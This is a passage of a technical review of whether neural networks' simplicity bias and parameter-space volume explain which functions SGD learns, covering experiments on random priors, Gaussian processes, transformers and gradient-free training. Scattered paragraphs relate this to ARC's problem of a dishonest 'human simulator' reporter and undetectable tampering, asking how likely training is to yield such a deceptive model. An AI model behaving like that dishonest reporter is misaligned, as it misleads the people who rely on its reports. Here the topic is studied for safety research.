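Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested whether the bias goes beyond the preference for low entropy that has been proved for single units. They trained a slightly smaller network on targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The network still made more mistakes on targets with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity, so a preference for low entropy can't be the whole bias.

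They also tried a more realistic four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. It labeled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With two classes there are 2^1000 possible labelings, so no labeling would come up twice. Instead of counting how often each labeling appeared, the researchers drew 250 settings of the weights and calculated the probability of each resulting labeling with a Gaussian process, the same wide-network approximation that De Palma and colleagues used. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbor with a different label. Labelings with a higher ratio had lower probabilities.

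The Gaussian approximation worked well in a case small enough to check by counting, with ten images of handwritten digits and 10^7 draws from a real network. With 1,000 images, the calculation needs a second approximation to turn normally distributed outputs into class labels. Two ways of doing this agreed to within about 10 percent on the logarithm of the probability. For a probability of 10^-100, a 10 percent difference in the logarithm changes the probability by a factor of 10^10, so the trend is more reliable than any single value.

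### Weakening the bias

These networks have a simplicity bias and also generalize well, but some other property could be responsible for the generalization. To find out, researchers need to change the bias and see whether generalization changes too. This is difficult with ReLUs, because changing the scale of the random weights barely affects the bias.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used a tanh network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of width 40. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution and varied its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8. Larger values of σ_w push a tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs have unrelated outputs.

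The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the prior of each function falls as 2^(-K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at σ_w = 1. If the bias were slightly weaker and the prior fell as, say, 2^(-0.9K), the functions with complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those with complexity 20.

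At σ_w = 8, nearly all the functions drawn were complex. The researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only 3 × 10^-39, so the simplest ones would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-14. A sample of 10^8 draws would almost never include one, so the 10^25 figure is also an extrapolation.

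Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They used 1,000 random starting points for each target.

| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets | Functions it typically found |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_w = 1 | much lower error than σ_w = 8 | poor | simpler than the target |
| σ_w = 8 | much higher error than σ_w = 1 | poor | more complex than the target |
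| Uniform choice among the 2^64 functions that fit | chance | chance | almost always very complex |

In 10^4 samples from another test with 100 training examples, the network with σ_w = 1 never found a solution with complexity much above 70, and the network with σ_w = 8 never found one much below 70.

The results were similar for fully connected networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their errors increased with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which make a tanh network more chaotic. When the researchers scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the network with the stronger simplicity bias lost much of its advantage.

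Changing σ_w also changes where training starts and how it proceeds, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the prior. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting the complexity of the trained networks without modeling training. They multiplied the prior at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the data. The predictions captured the main trends for both values of σ_w.

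A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 - ε)^m. If it is wrong on a quarter of inputs, it has about a one in 100 million chance of fitting 64 examples. With a flat prior over complexity, the data can therefore eliminate most of the volume of bad functions. At σ_w = 8, there are too many complex functions for 64 examples to do this. But the calculation assumes that any input could appear in training. A function that is wrong only on inputs that training never covers, such as cases of ARC's undetectable tampering, fits the data however many examples there are. Its share of the volume depends only on the prior.

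### Networks that prefer complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a network create the bias. They took networks with random weights and two real-valued inputs, and evaluated them on a grid of points, so that each function became a grayscale picture. They then measured how much of the picture was high-frequency, what order of polynomial was needed to approximate it, and how well Lempel-Ziv compressed it. The three measures agreed closely.

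| Makes random functions simpler | No effect | Makes random functions more complex |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs and similar activation functions | Width of the layers | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the threshold terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread | | More layers |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | | Multiplying internal signals by one another |

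Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width had no effect, which fits the earlier inference from the coding bound that the number of parameters should hardly matter.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its weights directly set the strength of each frequency in the output, and random weights produced pictures that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but it was useless in practice because it didn't generalize. Other researchers have since designed activation functions that give networks a bias toward complexity, according to *Sometimes less is more* (2026).

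A bias toward simplicity is harmful if the right answer is complex. In one of Teney and colleagues' tasks, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the label changes as the sum increases. A ReLU network could fit the training data in all three versions, but generalized only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three once the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. Others failed with every constant the researchers tried, so having the right level of complexity isn't enough to generalize.

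In another task, two rules fit the training data. Each input was a handwritten digit next to a colored band, and the correct output was a number that matched both the digit and the intensity of the color. The researchers wanted the network to read the digit, but the rule based on color was simpler. They tested which rule a network had learned by using images where only the digit or only the color still predicted the answer. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the color. Reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate level of complexity and then declined. The simplicity bias therefore favored the bad model in this task, and how strongly it did so depended on the activation function and scaling constant.

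### Transformers

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers push toward complexity by multiplying internal signals by one another, while layer normalization and residual connections push toward simplicity. Teney and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and had each untrained network generate 100 tokens, the units of text that such models process. The sequences were relatively simple on average. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation function with tanh or sine made them more complex, and replacing it with ReLUs made them simpler. However, this experiment measured the complexity of one output sequence for each network, not of the function from inputs to outputs.

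In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the sensitivity of the functions that random networks compute, which is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. Sensitivity is close to 1/2 for nearly all functions and exactly 1 for parity. Most of their tests used strings of 20 bits, with 75 to 1,000 random networks for each design. When they drew weights uniformly between -10 and 10, transformers had much lower sensitivity than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. With the usual initialization, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller.

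Bhattamishra and colleagues found that trained transformers also reached lower sensitivity than LSTMs when both had to fit random labels on bit strings. They did not find this difference on two datasets of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, so it may not carry over to ordinary text.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the number of N-bit strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A transformer with random weights almost surely has at least N^((D-1)/(2L) - 5) such strings once N is large enough, where L is the number of layers and D is the number of values the network stores at each position. A function chosen uniformly at random usually has no more than two.

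Attention averages over the whole string, so changing one bit out of N usually changes the output by on the order of 1/N. Layer normalization can magnify this change by dividing by a number close to zero, but that number is small enough in only a tiny part of the weight space. Real transformers usually add a small constant to prevent such divisions. Kövér and colleagues showed that with this constant, no fixed setting of the weights can compute a non-constant function with a fixed margin of confidence on arbitrarily long strings.

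Parity has no strings of this kind, so its volume approaches zero as inputs get longer. The same is true of the function that returns the first bit. That function has nearly the shortest possible program and an average of only one sensitive bit per string, yet a random transformer almost never computes it on long strings. This suggests that a transformer's prior depends more on how little each input bit affects the output than on program length.

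The theorem applies only to long strings. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and stores 768 values at each position, which would make the bound about N^27. There are only 2^N strings of N bits, so the bound can't hold for a transformer of that size until N is over 200. In experiments with four initialization schemes, Kövér and colleagues found that random transformers had even lower sensitivity than the theorem predicts. Trained transformers learned to return the first bit at moderate lengths but failed to learn parity.

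Results are also mixed on whether trained transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which they learned the shortest such program in RASP, a language based on the operations of a transformer. *ALTA* (2024), which introduced a similar language, compared trained transformers with two programs for parity, a 7-rule program that works through the bits in sequence and a 31-rule program that counts the 1s. The transformers behaved more like the longer program, which needs fewer layers to run.

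A bias toward low-sensitivity functions can also lead a transformer to learn the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy inputs fail to learn some functions because of this bias, while a learner that favored high sensitivity might succeed.

### From random weights to pretrained models

Counting how often each function is drawn works for seven input bits because there are few enough functions for some to repeat. With 20 bits there are 2^1,048,576 functions, so Bhattamishra and colleagues could measure the average sensitivity of random transformers but not the probability of any particular function. Two functions with the same sensitivity could have very different volumes. Random draws also can't show whether SGD finds some of the functions that fit the data more often than their volumes would suggest.

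Engineers usually adapt a language model already trained on a large amount of text instead of starting from random weights. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested such a model, OpenAI's GPT-3, on number sequences. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that generates it in a simple language. GPT-3 gave simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and this bias was stronger in larger versions. GPT models with random weights also gave simple sequences higher probability.

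Sampling from a network with fixed weights shows which sequences those weights make likely, but a prior over functions requires a distribution over weights. For a trained model, that distribution would cover the changes that further training might make, and there is no standard choice for it. ARC's reporter would be attached to a trained predictor, so its prior would depend on what the predictor already computes. A function that is very complex to compute from the camera footage might need only a few weights in the reporter if the predictor already computes most of it. One could sample random reporters on top of a fixed predictor to estimate how much of weight space produces each function, but these experiments sampled whole untrained networks.

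## Experiments comparing trained networks with random sampling

The volume of bad models that fit the training data predicts the chance of training one only if SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling does. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared estimates of the probability that random sampling finds a function, P_B(f|S), with estimates of the probability that SGD finds the same function, P_SGD(f|S).

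### Counting functions on 100 images

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs learned from 10,000 images to output 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones.

Two trained networks would almost never agree on every possible image, so the researchers used a coarser way to count functions. They set aside 100 test images and treated any two networks that fit the training data as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100. There are 2^100 possible labelings, or about 10^30. The researchers used the correct labels only to count each function's errors.

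To estimate P_SGD(f|S), the researchers trained the network many times, each time starting from new random weights and stopping when it first classified every training image correctly. They recorded each trained network's labels on the test images and discarded any run that never reached perfect training accuracy. Most of their experiments used between 10^4 and 10^6 trained networks, and they estimated a function's probability as its frequency among those networks.

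### Estimating the posterior with a Gaussian process

Drawing random networks until one fits the training data is infeasible, because a random network almost never labels 10,000 images correctly. Mingard and colleagues instead estimated the random-sampling side of the comparison with a Gaussian process, an approximation for wide networks that treats a network's outputs on any set of inputs as jointly normal.

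The approximation works because each unit in a wide network adds up signals from many units in the previous layer, and with random weights this sum is approximately normally distributed. The covariance between the outputs for any two images can be calculated layer by layer, using a formula that depends on the architecture. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee et al., 2017) found that the performance of trained networks approaches that of the matching Gaussian process as the networks get wider.

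Let K be the matrix of covariances among the training images, k the list of covariances between one test image and the training images, and c the test image's own variance. Let y be the list of training targets, with -1 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. Given the training data, the output on the test image is normal with

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)^(-1) y

variance = c - kᵀ(K + σ²I)^(-1) k,

where I is the identity matrix and σ² is a small allowance for error, set to 0.002. The researchers sampled the outputs for all 100 test images together, converted positive outputs to 1 and the rest to 0, and counted how often each labeling came up.

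For example, suppose there is one training image, with target 1, and one test image. The network's outputs on the two images each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If we ignore the error allowance, the test output has mean 0.9 and variance 0.19, so it is positive about 98 percent of the time. If the correlation is 0.5 instead, it is positive about 72 percent of the time.

This differs slightly from guess and check, which keeps every network that gets the labels right, even if its outputs are far from 1 and -1. In the example with correlation 0.9, requiring only a positive output on the training image lowers the figure from 98 percent to 86 percent. Mingard and colleagues used the stricter condition for networks trained on squared error, which also pushes outputs toward 1 and -1. For networks trained on cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, they conditioned on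 the labels alone, which requires a further approximation called expectation propagation.

### A million trained networks

For the main result, the researchers trained a million networks with SGD on squared error and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. A single labeling, with one error, accounted for about half of each distribution. The same few tens of labelings held 90 percent of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each labeling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. This is close agreement, given that the average posterior probability of a labeling is about 10^-30.

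The average error was 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process and 1.88 percent for SGD. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 99.96 percent of the posterior's probability and 97.70 percent of SGD's. About 23,000 of the million trained networks, or 2.3 percent, learned functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

Agreement about a handful of hard digits could explain much of the agreement about the 913 functions, so the functions are not 913 independent confirmations. Some digits were far harder to classify than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labeling was roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Ten ambiguous images are enough to create 2^10, or 1,024, labelings.

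Still, comparing the probabilities of individual functions is a stricter test than comparing average errors. Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69 percent, between the other two, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8 percent of SGD's probability. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard pointed out two low-error functions that SGD found about 5 percent of the time but to which the tangent kernel gave a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000 or less.

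### Functions too rare to observe

Only about 167,000 of the 10^30 labelings have three errors or fewer. For these to hold most of the probability, each labeling with many errors must have an extremely low probability. The researchers checked this by flipping random sets of labels in the correct labeling and using the Gaussian process to estimate the posterior probability of each altered labeling. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors rose. Across their experiments, posterior probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

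The researchers couldn't check whether SGD follows the same trend at very low probabilities, because a function with a probability well below one in a million will usually not appear in a million training runs. They also considered frequencies below ten too unreliable to plot, so the comparison covers about five orders of magnitude. They wrote that they "can only conjecture" that SGD's probabilities keep falling exponentially beyond that range.

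This limit matters for safety because a dangerous function could have a posterior probability of 10^-12 while SGD finds it with probability 10^-7. A million runs would probably miss it, and the published results would look the same. If a function never appears in a million runs, we can be 95 percent confident only that its probability is below about three in a million. Many rare functions can also add up to a substantial probability, as they did for the 23,000 networks outside the posterior sample.

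This method also can't distinguish between functions that agree on all the test images. If a person could judge all 100 test scenes correctly, ARC's direct translator and human simulator would count as one function. Telling them apart would require test scenes with tampering that a person can't detect. Mingard and colleagues took their test images from the same collection as the training images, so their results don't show which functions SGD tends to find when the functions differ only on unusual inputs. Adding many more inputs takes far more computation, because doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

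### Other data and optimizers

The researchers repeated the comparison with other networks and datasets. All the networks in the table were trained on squared error, and "shared functions" are those that appeared in both samples.

| Network and data | Average error, Gaussian process | Average error, trained networks | Posterior probability of shared functions | Trained networks' probability of shared functions |
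|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.61% | 1.88% | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Fully connected, radar signals from the ionosphere | 5.41% | 4.59% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| LSTM, movie reviews | 5.04% | 5.22% | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| Fully connected, digits with 20% of training labels randomized | 5.80% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

The percentages for shared functions depend partly on sample size, and the LSTM row is based on only 2,200 trained networks. The two methods agreed much more closely for a convolutional network trained on photographs of clothing, where both produced the same function over 99 percent of the time.

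In the last row, SGD found nearly all the functions with a high posterior probability, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions missing from the posterior sample. Mingard and colleagues offered a rough explanation. The posterior measures how many weight settings compute a function, while P_SGD measures how many starting points lead to it. If one function has a vastly larger volume than another, more starting points will probably lead to it too. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so other influences on training can matter more. By the same reasoning, if a truthful reporter and a dishonest one had similar volumes, the details of training could decide which one is learned.

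Trained networks and random sampling also agreed better with more training data. With 1,000 digits, networks trained by Adagrad, a variant of SGD, had an average error of 2.68 percent, about half the Gaussian process's 5.29 percent, and Adagrad found a function from the posterior sample only about 40 percent of the time. With 10,000 digits, the errors were 1.14 percent for Adagrad and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process, and the probabilities of individual functions agreed much better.

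The average error also depended on the optimizer. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, it was 1.02 percent for RMSprop, 1.23 percent for Adadelta, 2.20 percent for Adam and 2.63 percent for Adagrad. The prior was the same for all four, and each one's probabilities correlated strongly with the posterior. The differences in error are tiny on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but the average error with Adagrad was still more than twice that with RMSprop.

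### Criticism and replies

The Gaussian process approximation is open to an obvious objection, because it describes infinitely wide networks and the experiments used finite ones. Mingard and colleagues tested it on the small network with seven binary inputs from the earlier sampling experiments. They drew 10^10 random settings of the weights and kept those that fit 32 of the 128 possible inputs. The probability that SGD found a given function correlated with the function's frequency among these samples, and the two had similar magnitudes, although with cross-entropy loss SGD found the most likely function about twice as often as random sampling did. Direct sampling avoids the approximation, but it works only for fairly simple target functions, because random draws would almost never fit a complex one. In an earlier test on a Boolean function, Valle Pérez and colleagues had also found close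 agreement between SGD and a Gaussian process, with some scatter.

The cross-entropy results are weaker evidence about absolute probabilities. Expectation propagation tends to underestimate these probabilities, so the researchers multiplied its estimates by a constant to make them add up properly. The constant was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar data and about 115,000 for the movie reviews. Multiplying by a constant doesn't affect the correlation, but it is partly why the magnitudes in those plots are similar.

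Skalse presented the work to AI safety researchers in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. In the discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that many of the plots departed far from equality and that the paper gave no statistical measure of fit. He thought the plots showed that the architecture contributes to the bias, but that they didn't rule out a contribution from SGD. After hearing from Mingard and reading the full paper, he agreed that the vast majority of the bias comes from the prior. He later called the work the most important on understanding neural networks at the time it came out.

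A rough calculation supports him, at least for the common functions. Picking out one of 2^100 labelings takes 100 bits. The prior and the training data together give the most common labeling a probability of about one half, so they supply about 99 of those bits. If SGD changes a probability by a factor of ten, it contributes about 3.3 bits.

Wentworth also worked out what a bias in SGD might look like. In *SGD's Bias* (2021), posting as johnswentworth, he started from the fact that each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the steps are partly random. They are more random in regions where the examples disagree about which way to move. If a random walker leaves one place twice as often as another, it will spend half as much time there in the long run. SGD should therefore drift toward regions where the gradient is less noisy. He derived the drift as

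-(η/2n) · ∇·Var(g),

where η is the step size, n is the number of examples in a batch, Var(g) is the covariance matrix of the gradient across examples, and ∇· is the divergence, which measures how this noise changes from place to place.

Steven Byrnes replied that uneven movement doesn't always cause drift. For example, air molecules have trouble escaping from the gaps in a pile of rocks, but the air there is no denser than elsewhere. Wentworth answered that molecules enter the pile no faster than they leave it, whereas a random walker moves from a noisy region into a quiet one faster than it comes back.

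The formula predicts that the drift depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and an experiment by Mingard and colleagues fits this. Quadrupling both Adam's batch size (from 128 to 512) and its learning rate left the probabilities of the leading functions nearly unchanged. But smaller batches reduced the error with cross-entropy loss and increased it with squared error, so a drift toward low-noise regions wouldn't reliably lead to better functions.

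Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, accepted random sampling as a good first-order approximation to SGD, but said that second-order effects clearly exist and that their importance is unclear. He also wondered whether training would look less like random search as it continued. Mingard and colleagues had continued some runs for 64 epochs, or passes through the training data, after the networks stopped making errors. With cross-entropy loss, this brought the probabilities closer to the posterior on average. However, 64 passes through 10,000 digits is very little training compared with what a large language model receives.

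Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, argued that SGD can't be exactly equivalent to random sampling because of double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak around the size where it can barely fit the training data, and then falls again. Shah thought random sampling wouldn't produce this pattern. He didn't think this contradicted the claim that most of the bias comes from the architecture and initialization. The main MNIST network had about 1.9 million weights for 10,000 examples, which probably put it well past the peak, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks near the peak.

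### Networks that learn features

The hidden layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines them into an answer. Mingard explains in his thesis that the match with the Gaussian process requires the weights in all but the last layer to stay close to their initial values. A very wide network can meet this condition because its random features already include enough useful ones.

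An experiment in the thesis shows how much width this takes. A five-layer convolutional network learned to classify MNIST digits with its hidden layers either frozen at their random initial weights or trained. It needed about 1,000 features to fit the training data with frozen layers, but 20 were enough when all the layers could learn.

Mingard then compared a convolutional network with its Gaussian process on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, which is harder than MNIST. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities was weaker than in the earlier experiments. Average performance differed by only 1.4 percentage points, but the two methods made mistakes on different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two images about 75 percent of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5 percent of the time. Mingard concluded that training had produced features that the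 Gaussian process doesn't capture.

This result doesn't prove that SGD ignores volume, because some of the mismatch may come from using the posterior of an infinitely wide network to approximate that of a finite one. In *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2020) studied training with added random noise and a penalty on large weights. They found that such training matches the Gaussian process of a random network in the limit of infinite width. At finite width they had to add corrections, and they showed how these can make convolutional networks better than their Gaussian processes at classifying images.

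Mingard found a different kind of failure in chaotic tanh networks, whose simplicity bias is weak. He trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST. With σ_w = 1, the average error was 0.29 percent for the trained networks and 0.23 percent for the Gaussian process. With σ_w = 5, these errors rose to 9.81 percent and 41.0 percent. But when he took a majority vote among many samples from the Gaussian process for each image, its error fell to about 10 percent, so the trained networks were behaving like the average of the posterior instead of like random draws from it.

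If SGD averages in this way, the volume of bad models could be a misleading estimate of the chance of getting one. Suppose models that make up 60 percent of the posterior give a false answer to some question. Random sampling would produce the false answer 60 percent of the time, but a network that follows the majority would give it nearly every time. If those models made up only 40 percent of the posterior, such a network would almost never give the false answer.

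The wide networks in the 2021 experiments showed a milder version of this effect. Mingard summarizes those results as P_SGD being roughly proportional to P_B raised to a power a, where a is usually 1 or slightly more. If a were 2, a function ten times as likely as another under the posterior would be a hundred times as likely under SGD. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker reached a similar conclusion from singular learning theory. They modeled the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and found that if SGD settles into a steady distribution near a solution, that distribution is a tempered posterior (a posterior raised to a power), adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region.

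### Larger networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can sample the posterior of a finite network without a Gaussian process. It explores the weights by simulating a particle moving over the loss surface. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues applied it to modern networks, although a single sample can take tens of thousands of epochs. They compared the posterior with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained separately from different starting points. Both generalized well, but their predictive distributions differed. The posterior did surprisingly badly when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, which is also when a bad model that fits the training data would cause trouble.

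In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues found that the posterior made worse predictions than SGD for the image classifier ResNet-20 and for a network that classified movie reviews. Both studies compared predictions averaged over many weight settings, so they don't show how often SGD finds any particular function. Unlike P_B(f|S), their posteriors also don't require a perfect fit to the training data.

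It is also hard to know whether such samples represent the posterior accurately. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that some of the sampling runs by Izmailov and colleagues took more than 60 million epochs to converge on CIFAR-10, and that other researchers later questioned whether even those runs had explored the whole posterior.

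## Tests of whether volume alone explains generalization

Most of the evidence from Mingard and colleagues came from a Gaussian process. Other researchers have sampled finite networks to test the volume hypothesis, which is that networks generalize well because the solutions that generalize well occupy a large volume of parameter space. If volume alone explains generalization, parameter settings picked at random from those that fit the training data, with no setting favored and no gradients used, should generalize as well as those found by SGD.

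### Training without gradients

The hypothesis got its name from *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), in which Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks by several methods that use no gradients. The simplest was guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. With small training sets, the gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the tendency to generalize doesn't depend strongly on the optimizer.

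Guess and check works only for tiny training sets. If random networks assigned labels by coin flip, about one in 65,536 would fit 16 examples with two classes, and about one in 4.3 billion would fit 32. Random networks aren't exactly like coin flips, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and got a different result. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 training images, and collected 2,000 networks by each method. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between -1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6 percent on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With a standard initialization, which uses smaller weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3 percent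 and guess and check's did not change.

The size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the outputs of these ReLU networks by the same constant, which doesn't change the predicted class. But it greatly affects SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients are close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then nearly stops, with the boundary between the classes still close to some of the training images. Starting from smaller weights, SGD keeps reducing the loss and moves the boundary further from those images.

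Volume still explains a good deal of this result. A network that ignored the training images would have an error of 50 percent, and random sampling by guess and check lowers this to 17.2 percent. But SGD's error is 3.7 percent, less than a quarter of the error from guess and check.

Some of the difference may arise because guess and check accepts a network that barely gets the labels right, while Peleg and Hein ran SGD for 60 epochs. They therefore also looked at SGD after one epoch, when its networks were about as close to misclassifying a training image as the random ones were. Among networks with similar margins, those from SGD were still more accurate. They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. SGD improved nearly all of these networks, which ended up about as good as networks trained in the ordinary way. Peleg and Hein inferred that, with so few examples, the functions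 that generalize well take up only a small part of the volume that fits the training data.

Peleg and Hein also disputed how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any classification, so comparing losses fairly requires dividing the outputs by some measure of scale. Chiang and colleagues divided by the product of the norms of the weight matrices, and found that wider random networks did better at a given loss. Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, and the trend reversed. They based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no such correction.

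On that measure, widening the network helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check. The chance that a random network fits the training data also stayed about the same, as expected from the coding bound. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore attributed the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. These results come from two-class problems with at most 32 training images.

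### Counting networks by their test scores

Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy, because arrangements with some energies are too rare to find by random sampling. In 2001, Fugao Wang and David Landau published an algorithm that solves this problem by steering a random walk toward the energies it has visited least. The same algorithm can estimate the volume of a neural network's weight settings that have a given training score and test score.

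Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, tested whether volume explains generalization in a small network that classified points on a spiral. Entropy here means the logarithm of volume, not the entropy of a function's outputs used in the theorems on random networks. Among the weight settings with no training errors, those with very high test accuracy filled the most volume, and deeper networks did better.

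In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to four tasks by treating the weights as moving particles, as in simulations of molecules. At low training loss, networks that generalized at least as well as those trained with SGD usually made up most of the volume. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000 units. These results looked like strong support for the volume hypothesis, although Peleg and Hein had found the opposite a year earlier.

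Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict. To test this, they used networks whose weights can only be -1 or 1. A network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, and g(A, Q) is the number that get A training examples and Q test examples right. Among the settings that fit all the training data, guess and check would almost always find one whose test score has the largest g. The algorithm estimates g as follows.

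1. Start from some setting of the weights. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of scores, and set a factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new scores, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. Otherwise, go back to the old setting.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of scores by f, and record a visit to that pair.
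5. When the visits are roughly even, for example when every pair has at least 80 percent of the average, clear the record and replace f with its square root. Repeat until f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose settings with 75 percent test accuracy are a million times as common as settings with 85 percent. An ordinary random walk would spend a million times as long in the common settings. With correct estimates of g, step 3 always accepts a move from a common setting to a rare one but accepts the reverse move only once in a million tries, so the walk spends equal time on both. Step 4 drives the estimates toward their correct values, because each visit raises the estimate for that pair and makes a return less likely. Lowering f then makes the corrections smaller.

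Pakman and colleagues sped this up by dividing the range of scores among several walkers, which sometimes exchanged settings where their ranges overlapped. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walker.

They tested three small convolutional networks with between 75,958 and 151,862 weights on all ten classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For comparison, they used gradient descent to train networks that also had binary weights. The table gives the most common test accuracy among random weight settings that fit the training data, then the test accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set, both in percent.

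| Data and network | 30 training examples | 300 training examples | 600 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Clothing, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
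| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on digits, the gap fell from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 points with 600. In every row, the gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30, but it never closed. For the deeper network on digits, it widened from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 points with 600.

Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100 percent accuracy, and comparing errors gives more mixed results. On digits, the random base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio for the base networks fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the digits results don't show volume explaining more of the generalization as the number of examples grows, at least up to 600.

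The advantage of gradient descent doesn't seem to come from the randomness of small batches. When Pakman and colleagues trained the networks on small batches, the average accuracy was lower than with the full training set in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though the results varied a lot between runs.

As the training set grew from 30 to 600 examples, the volume of settings that fit the data also became more concentrated around the most common test score. This makes the typical network more predictable, but it provides little information about very bad ones, because the researchers measured only a window of about ten percentage points of test accuracy around that score. They also caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

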